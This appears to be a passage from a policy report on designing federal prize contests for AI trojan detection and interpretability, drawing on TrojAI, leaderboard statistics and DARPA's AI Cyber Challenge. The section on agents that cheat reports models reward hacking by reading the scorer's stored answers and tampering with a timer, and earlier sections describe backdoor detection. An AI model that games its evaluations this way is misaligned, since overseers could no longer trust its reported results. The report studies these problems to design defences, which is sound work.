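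The teams settled on two approaches. In weight analysis, a program calculates statistics about a model's weights, such as their average and spread, and a classifier learns from labelled models which patterns go with trojans. This method is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model, and in several rounds one team's software checked the whole test set in under 20 minutes. But it needs labelled examples, and it works less well on larger models, which have more room to hide a trojan.

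Trigger inversion searches for a small change that pushes the model towards the same wrong answer when added to many different inputs. If the search finds one, the model probably has a trojan, and the inspector has a possible trigger to test. The search takes a lot of computing, and it can miss a trigger that is large, variable or hard to tell from ordinary data.

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. As in the lie-detection contest, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

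| Round | Task of the models | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Judging sentiment | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| September 2022 | Classifying traffic signs | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
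| July 2023 | Playing a simple game | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Neither approach won everywhere, so a contest that prescribed one of them would have missed good entries. The scores don't rise steadily, because NIST kept changing the task. Competing teams reported some of the scores themselves, in chapters about their own methods. The later rounds were also small. With 48 models, half of them trojaned, a score of 0.71 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way.

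The perfect scores on language models need the most caution. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still classify all 12 models correctly 28% of the time. The testers later took the four entries with perfect scores and ran them on 12 other language models, whose trojans worked less reliably. Their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The same experiment on question-answering models lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05.

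### Clean models that look guilty

Detectors also flagged clean models, in which nobody had planted a trojan. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, counting each team's best entry. Reese and colleagues call these models candidates for natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may rely on the grass to identify them.

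To test whether such weaknesses exist, the researchers searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign models misread a sign. On models with a planted trojan, many of the most effective patches reproduced the trojan's behaviour. After the researchers excluded those, patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones.

A model is marked "clean" if the organisers planted no fault in it, but it may still have weaknesses of its own. An entrant whose software finds a real weakness in a clean model loses points and could reasonably dispute the result. The rules could let entrants submit the trigger they found, and drop the model from everyone's score if the trigger works on new inputs. Organisers would have to say in advance how small and how reliable a trigger must be, because a large enough patch will fool almost any model.

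### Detectors that did not travel

NIST tested each detector from three early image rounds on the models from the other two. One team did well in the December 2020 round, but its detector did poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021, although the basic task was the same. Another team's later entries transferred better. Each time teams moved from images to language, they had to do substantial further work beyond changing settings.

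The programme left much of the current technology untested, including, according to Reese and colleagues, audio models, reasoning models, agents and the largest language models. They consider two problems unsolved: finding trojans in today's large language models, and removing a trojan completely without damaging the model. They recommend that organisations combine several safeguards and keep monitoring models after deployment.

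NIST's *Results* warns that the leaderboard's figures describe a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality, so an agency should word its announcement of a winner carefully. If the government wants a general method, at least part of the final test should use a kind of model that entrants had no chance to practise on.

TrojAI produced a little over 150 publications, according to a count by its programme manager reported by AFCEA. Most prizes could not support that much research, because the teams needed years of salaries.

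### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

NIST had to change its main measure during the programme. At first it used cross-entropy, which gives an entry a penalty of −ln p for each model, where p is the probability the entry assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. An entry that assigns 50% every time scores 0.69. If an entry gives a trojaned model a 99% probability of being clean, the penalty for that model is 4.6.

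One entry in August 2020 had an AUROC of 0.71, well above guessing, and a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than guessing. It often ranked the more suspicious models correctly, but its probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1. Teams learned to avoid such extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. NIST eventually made AUROC the main measure.

AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can score every trojaned model above every clean one and still give them all less than a 50% probability of being trojaned. A buyer checking a single model has no others to rank it against and needs a yes or no. Organisers could rank entries by AUROC but also require each entrant to commit to a threshold, then report the entry's false alarms and misses at that threshold.

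The scoring in the trojan-removal rounds had a subtler problem, because an entry that returned every model unchanged would get full marks on the clean models and zero on the trojaned ones. For a trojaned model, the score was the fraction of the trojan's effect that the entry removed, multiplied by the fraction of the model's ordinary ability that it kept. For a clean model, only the second fraction counted.

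In the language-model round of October 2024, the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 hidden models were clean, so an entry that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and an entry with the same name as NIST's sample code came third of seven with 0.45. Organisers can measure this baseline in an afternoon by scoring an entry that does nothing, and they should publish its result next to the others.

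### Why the top score is too high

Even with a sound measure, the entry at the top of a leaderboard is usually less accurate than its score suggests. Suppose 200 entries each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the organisers test them on 300 hidden models. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or 2.3 percentage points. If the entries make their errors independently, the highest score will on average be about 2.75 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner is therefore likely to score about 86%, and its lead is due entirely to chance because all the entries are equally accurate.

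Real entries make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two entries' errors is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 4.5 points. In TrojAI's first nine rounds, the confidence scores of the better detectors had an average correlation of 0.68 to 0.87. The scores agreed partly because the detectors were right about the same models, so their errors were probably less correlated.

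Who gets the prize money can depend on this kind of luck. In the question-answering round of September 2021, a team that included Purdue University had the best single detector on the test set, with a cross-entropy of 0.307, compared with 0.328 for an entry from the International Computer Science Institute. On the holdout set, the Institute's entry led with 0.399, and the Purdue team's had 0.436. The top team also changed between the two sets in the first round, and in the fifth round the leader on the test set only tied for first on the holdout set.

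#### Learning from the scoreboard

Entrants can use the scores they get back to fit their entries to the test, which is called overfitting. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, demonstrates an attack that does this without any knowledge of the subject.

Suppose an entrant submits random guesses and sees the score. She keeps the guesses if the score is above 50% and reverses them if it is below. After 200 rounds, she submits the majority vote of all the sets. Each set is right slightly more often than chance on the test models, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 300 test models, the vote should score about 74%, but on new models it would score 50%.

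Running the entries on a secret server doesn't prevent this, because a program can derive each random guess from a few digits of the model's weights and repeat it in later runs. At one submission every 12 hours, the attack would take 100 days. Few people would do it on purpose, but an honest team that tries 200 small variations and keeps whatever raises its score is doing something similar.

### Keeping the final test honest

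The most effective remedy is a second hidden test set that the organisers use once, after entries close. An entry that ranked high through luck or by fitting the first set will then drop in the ranking. The organisers should test only a few finalists on it, because choosing the best of all 200 entries would bring back the same 6-point error. With five equally good finalists, the expected excess is under 3 points. If the agency wants to publish the winner's accuracy, it should measure it on a third set.

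A small lead on the final set may be due to chance. Suppose two finalists disagree on 30 of 300 models, and one is right on 20 of those and the other on 10. The lead is 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Two equally good entries would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. The organisers should specify in the rules how large a lead counts as a win.

Limiting submissions also helps, provided the limit applies to whole teams. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 was a true prize contest, with a $50,000 pool, on the same problem as TrojAI. Its organisers allowed five submissions in the final phase and hid the scores. But zhentingwang (2022), who asked about the limit in *Max submission times for test phase*, was told that the contest platform counted submissions per participant, which gave large teams an advantage. In Trojan Detection Challenge's *Test phase has started*,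 the organisers promised to add up each team's submissions and remove any after the fifth. Since the best of the five counted, a team could still gain a little by submitting five versions of the same method.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80%, an entry that scores 81.5% still shows 80%, while one that scores 82.6% shows 82%. A team that submits random guesses almost always sees its old score, so it can't tell which guesses to keep.

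With k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder mathematically guarantees that the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions hardly matters, because it appears only inside the logarithm. But with 200 submissions and 300 models, the expression comes to 0.33, or 33 points, which is too loose a bound to be much use for a test of TrojAI's size. The Ladder is easy to use, does no harm and should still make the scoreboard much harder to exploit, but a small contest also needs the second hidden set.

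#### Less overfitting than feared

There is good evidence that ordinary entrants overfit less than they could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Rebecca Roelofs and co-authors, 2019) examined over a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data and ranks them at the end on another part. The two sets of scores were usually close, even when teams had submitted many times. Larger gaps tended to occur where the test set was small or the organisers had not split the data at random.

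When NIST compared the sets for TrojAI's February 2021 round, teams often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. Across the first nine rounds, the best single detector's cross-entropy differed by an average of 14% between the test and holdout sets.

Combinations of detectors were less stable. The testers trained a formula to merge the outputs of the best entries. For the August 2020 round, its cross-entropy was 0.267 on the test set but 0.716 on the holdout, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

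The Kaggle result should reassure an agency that can afford thousands of test cases. But trojaned models are expensive, and TrojAI's hidden test sets ranged from 12 to 504 models. With test sets that small, luck is a problem even if every entrant behaves perfectly.

### Judging without a score

A leaderboard can't rank a paper on how neural networks store information, so a phase for "unique basic research" under S. 3336 would need human judges. An experiment at the 2014 NIPS conference indicates how much they might disagree. Two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at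 identifying the best ones.

Adding judges makes the average score more reliable, but only slowly. Suppose the true merits of the entries vary with a standard deviation of 1 point out of ten, and each judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5. With m judges, the share of the variation in the average score that reflects merit is m/(m + 2.25), which is 31% for one judge, 57% for three and 80% for nine. An agency could have three judges screen every entry, a task that suits the strengths Cortes and Lawrence found in panels, and use the larger panel only for a few finalists.

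This only works if the judges' errors are independent. Judges should therefore write down their scores and reasons before they talk to each other, and the organisers should keep those first scores. In an open discussion, the most senior person may decide the result for all nine judges.

#### Blinding and conflicts

Entrants' names also influence judges. For a 2017 conference on web search, Andrew Tomkins and co-authors compared reviewers who could see authors' names with reviewers who could not. Those who could see the names were more likely to favour papers by famous authors and by people from leading universities and companies. A prize meant to find unknown researchers should hide entrants' names from its judges.

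Blind judging is difficult in interpretability because the field is small and a judge may recognise a laboratory from its methods. Staff can at least remove names, acknowledgements and file paths, and ask entrants to submit unpublished work. Staff can also ask each judge to guess who wrote an entry. If most guesses are right, the blinding has failed, and organisers should know that before they rely on the scores.

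A staff member still has to see entrants' names to apply the legal rules on conflicts of interest. That person should assign entries to judges and have no vote. The law doesn't cover intellectual rivalry, such as when a judge has spent ten years on a competing method. Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave no competent judges, so it is better to include people from several schools of thought and give no single judge a veto.

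TrojAI kept its testers separate from its competitors. NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories built the models and analysed the results, while other organisations built the detectors. A prize should do the same, and whoever writes the public account of what the winners achieved should also be independent of the competitors.

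#### Replication

Judges who only read a paper can't tell whether its experiment works. Before awarding prizes, the organisers should hire researchers with no stake in the outcome to rerun each finalist's main experiment from the submitted code. These researchers should also try the experiment on a model that the entrant did not choose. If an entrant reports that suppressing a certain feature stops a scanner from flagging knives, the researchers could look for the same effect in a second scanner.

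The rulebook has to define successful replication too, perhaps as an effect in the same direction and at least half as large as the entrant claimed. The replicators should get the same fee whatever they find. If the code fails to run, the entrant should have a week to fix it, because TrojAI's own teams struggled to make research software run without supervision. Replication could easily add two or three months to a contest and, if there are many finalists, use up much of a $2 million annual budget.

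### Entries made by AI agents

A growing share of entries may come from AI agents. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors published work on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do AI safety research. An agent that can propose, test and revise a detector can work on an entry without rest, and one person could run hundreds of such agents.

That would strain every procedure based on the number of entries. With 10,000 equally good entries instead of 200, the top score on 300 models would be expected to overstate true performance by nearly 9 points instead of about 6. Agents are also well suited to trying small variations and keeping whatever raises their scores. Organisers should show scores less often and count submissions per verified person or organisation, however many agents each one uses.

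AI agents would strain judging panels more than leaderboards, since they can write plausible papers much faster than experts can read them. The organisers could allow one paper per entrant and require working code that passes an automatic check before a judge sees the entry. They could also interview the finalists to find out whether they can explain why their methods work. An entrant who can't may still have a good detector, but is a poor candidate for a prize in basic research.

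Banning AI help would be hard to enforce and would exclude useful work. Under the prize statute, only people and organisations can receive prize money, so an AI agent can't win it, and whoever enters the agent's work can be held responsible for it. Entrants should say how they used agents and keep records of what the agents did. Those records matter most when an agent has found a way to score well without doing the task.

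#### Agents that cheat

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote about models that cheat on tests. It had described the problem in detail a year earlier in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one case, a model had to write a faster version of a program. It searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with the timer.

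METR found cheating in about 30% of that model's runs on one set of research tasks and in less than 1% of its runs on a broader set. It suggested that this was because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Organisers should therefore publish the scoring formula but keep the scoring program and the answers where entries cannot access them.

TrojAI already did much of this. The container ran in its own virtual machine with no network connection, and the scoring program calculated the result elsewhere after the run ended. The weak point is whatever the entry can see. If the trojaned models have slightly larger files, or all carry later dates, an agent may notice the difference long before a human would.

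Organisers could find such leaks easily by including some cases that nobody can solve. They could train a batch of clean models, label a random half "trojaned", and store the whole batch exactly like the other test models. No detector that examines only the models can do better than chance on these, so an entry that clearly does must be using leaked labels. The organisers would leave these models out of the ranking.

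An entrant may not know that her agent cheated, so the rules should let the organisers disqualify an entry without proving that she meant to deceive. The rules should also say that a high score counts only if it comes from solving the stated task. Someone has to read the winning code and the agent's records before the agency pays. The organisers should test the finalists on a last set of models built after entries have closed, so that no agent can have found the answers in advance.

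## Dividing the money, supporting entrants and following up

A sound test attracts good entries only if researchers can afford to compete. Suppose n equally good teams each spend c to compete for a prize V, and the best entry always wins. Each team wins V/n on average, so entering covers its cost if V/n is at least c. A $1 million prize therefore supports 16 teams that spend $60,000 each, but only one that spends $600,000.

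S. 3336 would authorise $10 million over five years for two competitions. If staff, computing and testing take 40% of that, each competition has $3 million for prizes, or $600,000 a year.

| Prize money | Teams spending $60,000 | Teams spending $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 (one competition, one year) | 10 | 1 |
| $1 million | 16 | 1 |
| $3 million (one competition, all five years) | 50 | 5 |

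The smaller budget might cover a doctoral student and some rented computing, and the larger one might pay a few engineers for a year. The bill could therefore fund a lively contest among students or one among a handful of companies. If the department spread the money evenly over five years, a company with costs of $600,000 would break even only if it had no rivals.

The 40% is an assumption, and a small contest can spend far more of its budget on running costs. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives the costs of a 2020 contest on managing electricity networks, which had 300 participants. Prizes, travel and a conference took €30,000 of the €390,000 total, or less than 8%. Most of the rest went on preparing data, engineering and scientific advice. These costs don't double when the prize does, so a contest with a bigger budget can spend a larger share on prizes. But a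 contest that needs hundreds of trojaned models will also spend more on testing.

### Motives other than money

Many people enter contests even when their expected winnings are small. The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films and drew 5,169 individuals and teams, who could expect less than $200 each on average (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011, *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*).

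Richard and colleagues list several other reasons to enter. Entrants learn skills, meet collaborators and get data that would be expensive for them to collect. Organisers can offer them authorship of a paper or a talk at a conference, and employers recruit from the rankings. TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, gives each member a public rating, and Google and Microsoft have encouraged some job applicants to get one.

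If these benefits are worth b to a team, entering is worthwhile when V/n + b is at least c. With b at $30,000, a $1 million prize supports 33 teams that spend $60,000 each, twice as many as before, but still only one that spends $600,000. Publication and reputation can therefore attract enough teams to a contest that is cheap to enter, such as one for attacks on chatbots or for studies of small open-weight models. They matter much less to a team that has to pay several salaries, unless it also has a product to sell.

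The sponsor can also lower c by supplying computing. If computing accounts for $200,000 of a team's $600,000 cost and the host provides it, $3 million in prizes supports seven teams instead of five. Buying that computing for seven teams would cost $1.4 million, and adding the same sum to the prize would also support seven. But the computing arrives before a team has any results, when a student or a small firm needs it most. The host gains much more if a company donates the computing or another agency has some to spare.

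### One large prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the best and second-best competitors, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, observe that he never said what the sponsor wanted to achieve. In their model, the sponsor has a fixed purse and wants the largest total effort from all the contestants. Each contestant knows her own ability but not her rivals', and chooses how much effort to make. The contestant who makes the most effort wins the first prize and the next wins the second, but all of them expend their effort whether or not they win.

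Whether the sponsor should offer one prize or several depends on how the burden on contestants grows with effort. If each extra hour of work burdens a contestant no more than the last, the sponsor should put the whole purse into one prize. If each extra hour is a greater burden, as when she has used up her working week and starts on her evenings, several prizes may be better.

A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able contestants, who are most likely to win it. A second prize encourages contestants of average ability, who have a better chance of coming second than first. But it makes the most able work less, because they now lose less by missing first prize. If each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, the effort gained from average contestants can exceed the effort lost from the most able.

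Total effort is a reasonable goal for a sponsor that wants more people to work on interpretability, but a poor one for an airport that needs one good scanner and has no use for the other entries. In the model, contestants also don't mind risk, which is unrealistic for students who have to pay rent.

Splitting the money into several prizes makes a competition more attractive to teams that dislike risk. Suppose ten equal teams compete for $1 million, and each values money by its square root, so four times as much money is only twice as good. A single prize gives each team a one in ten chance of $1 million, which is worth as much to the team as a guaranteed $10,000. Five prizes of $200,000 give each team an even chance of winning one, which is worth as much as a guaranteed $50,000. The average payout is $100,000 either way. Real teams have other income and would mind the risk less, but they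 would still prefer the five prizes. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, find that with many contestants who dislike risk, the best purse typically has many prizes that decrease gradually with rank.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) argue for a single prize in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. Contestants in their model choose how big a gamble to take as well as how hard to work, much as a researcher can choose between an untried idea and a small improvement to a known method. A winner-take-all contest produces the highest expected effort in this model under many assumptions about how quickly extra effort gets harder. These include the case where each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, for which Moldovanu and Sela sometimes recommend several prizes.

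A sponsor therefore can't decide from the theory alone and has to consider who is likely to enter. Several prizes suit an interpretability contest aimed at students and small laboratories, which can't risk a year's work on a single prize. A large first prize is easier to justify in a robustness contest among companies, which can spread the risk over other projects.

Federal agencies still offer very large single prizes. TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition* reports that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality is offering one prize of $5.35 million for an AI-based method of gathering and analysing clinical evidence. By the formula above, that prize could support eight teams with costs of $600,000 each, but without stage awards, the seven that didn't win would each lose the full $600,000.

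### How many rivals

More entrants give the sponsor more chances of a good result, but each entrant is less likely to win and may try less hard. Much of the earlier economic theory supported restricting entry, and in some models the ideal number of competitors was two. Boudreau and colleagues tested this on 9,661 TopCoder contests covering 645 problems.

TopCoder gave hundreds of programmers the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. It divided the programmers into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Room sizes varied, so the researchers could compare how programmers did on the same problem against different numbers of rivals. From 2004 TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random, which makes it less likely that stronger programmers ended up in larger or smaller rooms. Automatic tests scored every solution, so the data include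 the losers as well as the winners.

Adding rivals lowered scores overall, though the best score fell less than the others. On problems that drew on one field of knowledge, where good programmers knew the standard approach, more rivals lowered the best score because competitors put in less effort. The best score improved with more rivals when a problem combined several fields. Uncertainty about the right approach also seemed to make competitors less discouraged by additional rivals.

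An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. If entries vary independently around an average, the best of 20 will typically be about 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of five. Suppose people also try less hard in the larger field, which lowers every score by 3 points. On a routine problem with a standard deviation of 2 points, the extra entries add only 1.4 points, so the sponsor ends up 1.6 points worse off. On an uncertain problem with a standard deviation of 10 points, they add 7, so the sponsor ends up 4 points better off.

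Interpretability looks like the second kind of problem, since nobody knows which approach will work, so an open contest makes sense. Hardening one type of scanner with a known method, such as adversarial training, is closer to the first. But the evidence comes from TopCoder tasks that took little over an hour. A long list of rivals might much more easily discourage a team that must pay salaries for a year.

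A contest in stages can start with many entrants and finish with few. Suppose a project costs $60,000 to try out and another $540,000 to finish. A single $3 million prize supports five teams that each commit $600,000 at the start. The sponsor could instead pay $350,000 to each of the four best teams after the trial stage and keep $1.6 million for the final prize. Each finalist can then expect to receive $750,000 and spend another $540,000, a gain of $210,000. If 14 teams enter, each has a four in 14 chance of that gain, which is worth the $60,000 that the trial costs. The same $3 million now supports trials of 14 approaches instead of five, and a finalist has to find only $190,000 of the later cost in advance.

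### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used stages on a much larger scale. DARPA organised it with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. According to ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting*, the prize money was up to $20 million when the White House announced the contest. DARPA's *AIxCC* gives the later total as $29.5 million. The last column below divides $3 million, the amount assumed above for one competition under S. 3336, in the same proportions.

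| Stage | AI Cyber Challenge | Same shares of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Small businesses, on their proposals | Seven awards of $1 million | Seven of about $100,000 |
| Semifinal | Seven awards of $2 million | Seven of about $200,000 |
| Final | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | About $410,000, $305,000 and $150,000 |

DARPA paid out 71% of the prize money before the final. The first awards were closer to grants, because DARPA chose the seven companies based on written proposals (DARPA, 2024). Government experts scored each concept's feasibility, technical approach and plan for open-source release. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) explains that these awards replaced a track that would have drawn on a federal research programme for small businesses.

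The semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Four of the finalists had received the small-business money, but the eventual winner, Team Atlanta, had not. Judges had picked those four companies for their promise, so they might have reached the final without it.

#### Access and scoring

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated a total of $350,000 in credits for using their language models, or $50,000 per finalist. In the scored round, each team could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

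*SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of the final. The group, which is not the one behind TRADES, had access to the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Many of its members belonged to Team Atlanta and others worked for the organisers, so they knew the contest well but were not independent of it.

The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on copies of real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed, up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program, and up to 1 for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. It could also link its findings about one flaw into a single report, which earned up to 7 points if every link was right and lost up to 7 if any was wrong. These weights reflected how much of a programmer's time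 each result would save or waste.

Fast answers scored up to twice as much as slow ones. To discourage guessing, the organisers also reduced a team's points on each project by more the less accurate its answers there were. A team that was 90% accurate lost almost nothing, one at 50% lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a rule in which a team with accuracy r keeps 1 − (1 − r)^4 of its points.

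This small penalty decided second place, as Trail of Bits (2025) had guessed before the data came out. Theori, a security company, had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, but it lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind. The lower place cost Theori $1.5 million. DARPA had published a draft of its scoring for comment months before the semifinal, so the principle should not have surprised any team.

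#### Results and costs

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Those 43 are 68% of the flaws planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in their later study.

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one large program filled their disks. Another finalist's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Standard methods, run separately under laboratory conditions, found 34 of the flaws and could patch about half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these methods reliably would have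 finished in the top three.

An agency that needs dependable software may want its contest to reward dependability, but one that wants new science should keep a technical fault, such as a full disk, from deciding the winner. DARPA held three unscored rehearsals before the final, but they did not expose every fault. An interpretability contest could also let a team restart a crashed program for a fixed loss of points.

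DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this counts only the $359,000 the teams spent on computing and language models, which leaves out salaries and the prize money. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. Seven teams could not have achieved that many on 63 flaws without repeats, so DARPA either counted repeats or calculated the average differently. The same spending comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, or $8,300 for each one patched.

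The teams used 38% of the money available to them for computing and language models. A sponsor that pays for actual use can therefore offer a generous allowance without spending all of it.

#### Release and later use

*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, notes that finalists had to open-source their systems and received support to commercialise them. All seven released theirs. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built the technology into software for critical infrastructure.

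The code was still hard to use after its release. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have one machine and no budget. Team Atlanta has since started OSS-CRS, a project to give the systems a common standard. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* describes the project as a way to bring the systems into ordinary use.

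There is some early evidence of use. In February 2026, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, reported that teams had found bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and another finalist's system. Neither fact shows how many programmers outside the original teams rely on this software. General-purpose language models became much better at finding flaws in early 2026, so some of the finalists' methods may already have cheaper substitutes.

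### What transfers to contests about AI models

The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded AI that secures ordinary software. It did not test whether the AI models themselves could resist attack or require entrants to explain how the models worked. S. 3336 is about those two problems, so the challenge's results provide little evidence about whether a prize would solve them.

The practices that transfer best are paying the prize money in stages, publishing draft scoring rules, holding rehearsals and penalizing guesses. Planting faults but also crediting entrants for finding real ones transfers just as well. It would have helped the TrojAI entrants whose software flagged natural weaknesses in clean models.

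The test itself transfers less well, because an input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, and an explanation of a neural network has no equivalent of a crash. Even in ordinary software, automatic checks missed many bad repairs. When Zhang and colleagues had experts read patches that had passed every automatic check, 38% of those written by Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, were wrong, as were 46% of those written by a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. A defence that blocks the known attacks on a chatbot could fail in the same way, so the organisers would have to budget for expert review as well as automatic scoring.

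Donated credits also have limited value for interpretability, because they give no access to a model's weights or internal activity. They are more useful in a robustness contest, where attackers often need only black-box access. But the donors' models would then be the targets, which would give the donors an interest in the contest's rules.

DARPA's prize money was almost three times the total authorisation in S. 3336. At the amounts in the table's last column, a finalist that also won one of the first awards would receive about $300,000 in stage money. That could support a small university group, but a company team with costs of $600,000 would need second place just to break even. Homeland Security could cut the field to three finalists or limit the contest to small models, but it shouldn't simply shrink each of the seven awards.

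### Repeating a contest that nobody won

DARPA's driverless-car races show why a sponsor shouldn't give up after one failure. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert within a time limit. The best entry travelled a little over seven miles, and nobody won. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

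Many teams returned with what they had learned, and everyone knew from the first race which problems were hard. If the sponsor had promised the money to whoever went furthest, it would have paid $1 million for a seven-mile drive. Because it had set a fixed standard instead, it kept the money for the next attempt.

An agency could do the same with a trojan-detection prize by setting a minimum score and carrying the money over if nobody reaches it. It would need new hidden models for the second attempt. It should also publish enough about the failures that newcomers, and not only the original teams, can learn from them. The improvement between the two races doesn't show how much the prize contributed, since sensors and computers also got better. Repeating a prize also wouldn't help if nobody knows how to test for its goal.

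### After the award

The rules have to cover some of the follow-up before anyone enters. If the agency wants open release, it should specify the licence, the required documents and a standard way to run each entry. It can then pay an independent group to install the winning program from the public release and run it on new cases. A program that works only on its inventors' computers would fail, and the agency could withhold the last part of the prize until the inventors fixed it. Replication should come before the award, and this later check tests whether people outside the winning team can use the result.

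Someone also has to maintain the software. DARPA added $1.4 million for integration, about 5% of its original purse. The same share of a $3 million purse would be $150,000, which might pay one engineer for a year. That could be enough to keep an interpretability tool working as new models appear, but not to install a defence in thousands of scanners.

For scanners, the natural next step is a contract. Homeland Security could promise in the notice to test the winning defence at one airport and to consider buying it if it meets a stated standard. The trial should use the airport's own false-alarm rate and costs, since a winning defence can still make the queue too long.

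#### An evaluation fixed in advance

Before the contest opens, the department should publish the measures it will use in its report to Congress. If it chooses them after seeing the results, it can always find one that improved. It should also hire an evaluator who has no part in running the contest.

The evaluation needs a baseline, such as the score of the best existing method on the hidden test before anyone enters. Even with a baseline, it may not be clear what caused an improvement. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and 86% in the final. The teams had improved their systems, but the tasks had also changed and language models had got better. The organisers could have separated these causes by running the semifinal systems on the final's tasks, once with the old language models and once with the new ones.

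Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers enter a baseline system of their own. They also regret that the contest's records were designed for live scoring, which often made it impossible to tell whether a system was unable to find a flaw or had broken down. Organisers need records that distinguish the two if a contest is meant to reveal gaps in a science.

A baseline can show that a field improved but not whether the prize caused the improvement, so the department also needs comparison topics. It could list six interpretability problems that are ready for a contest, such as finding trojans in language models or diagnosing failures without access to the weights, and choose three at random to receive prizes of $1 million each. It would then measure progress on all six.

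There are 20 ways to choose three topics from six. If the prizes had no effect, the chance that the three prize topics would make the most progress is one in 20. If only one of the six had a prize, the chance of it coming first by luck would be one in six, so that result would be much weaker evidence. Dividing the money has two drawbacks. A $1 million prize won't attract teams that spend $600,000, and the organisers would have to build six tests.

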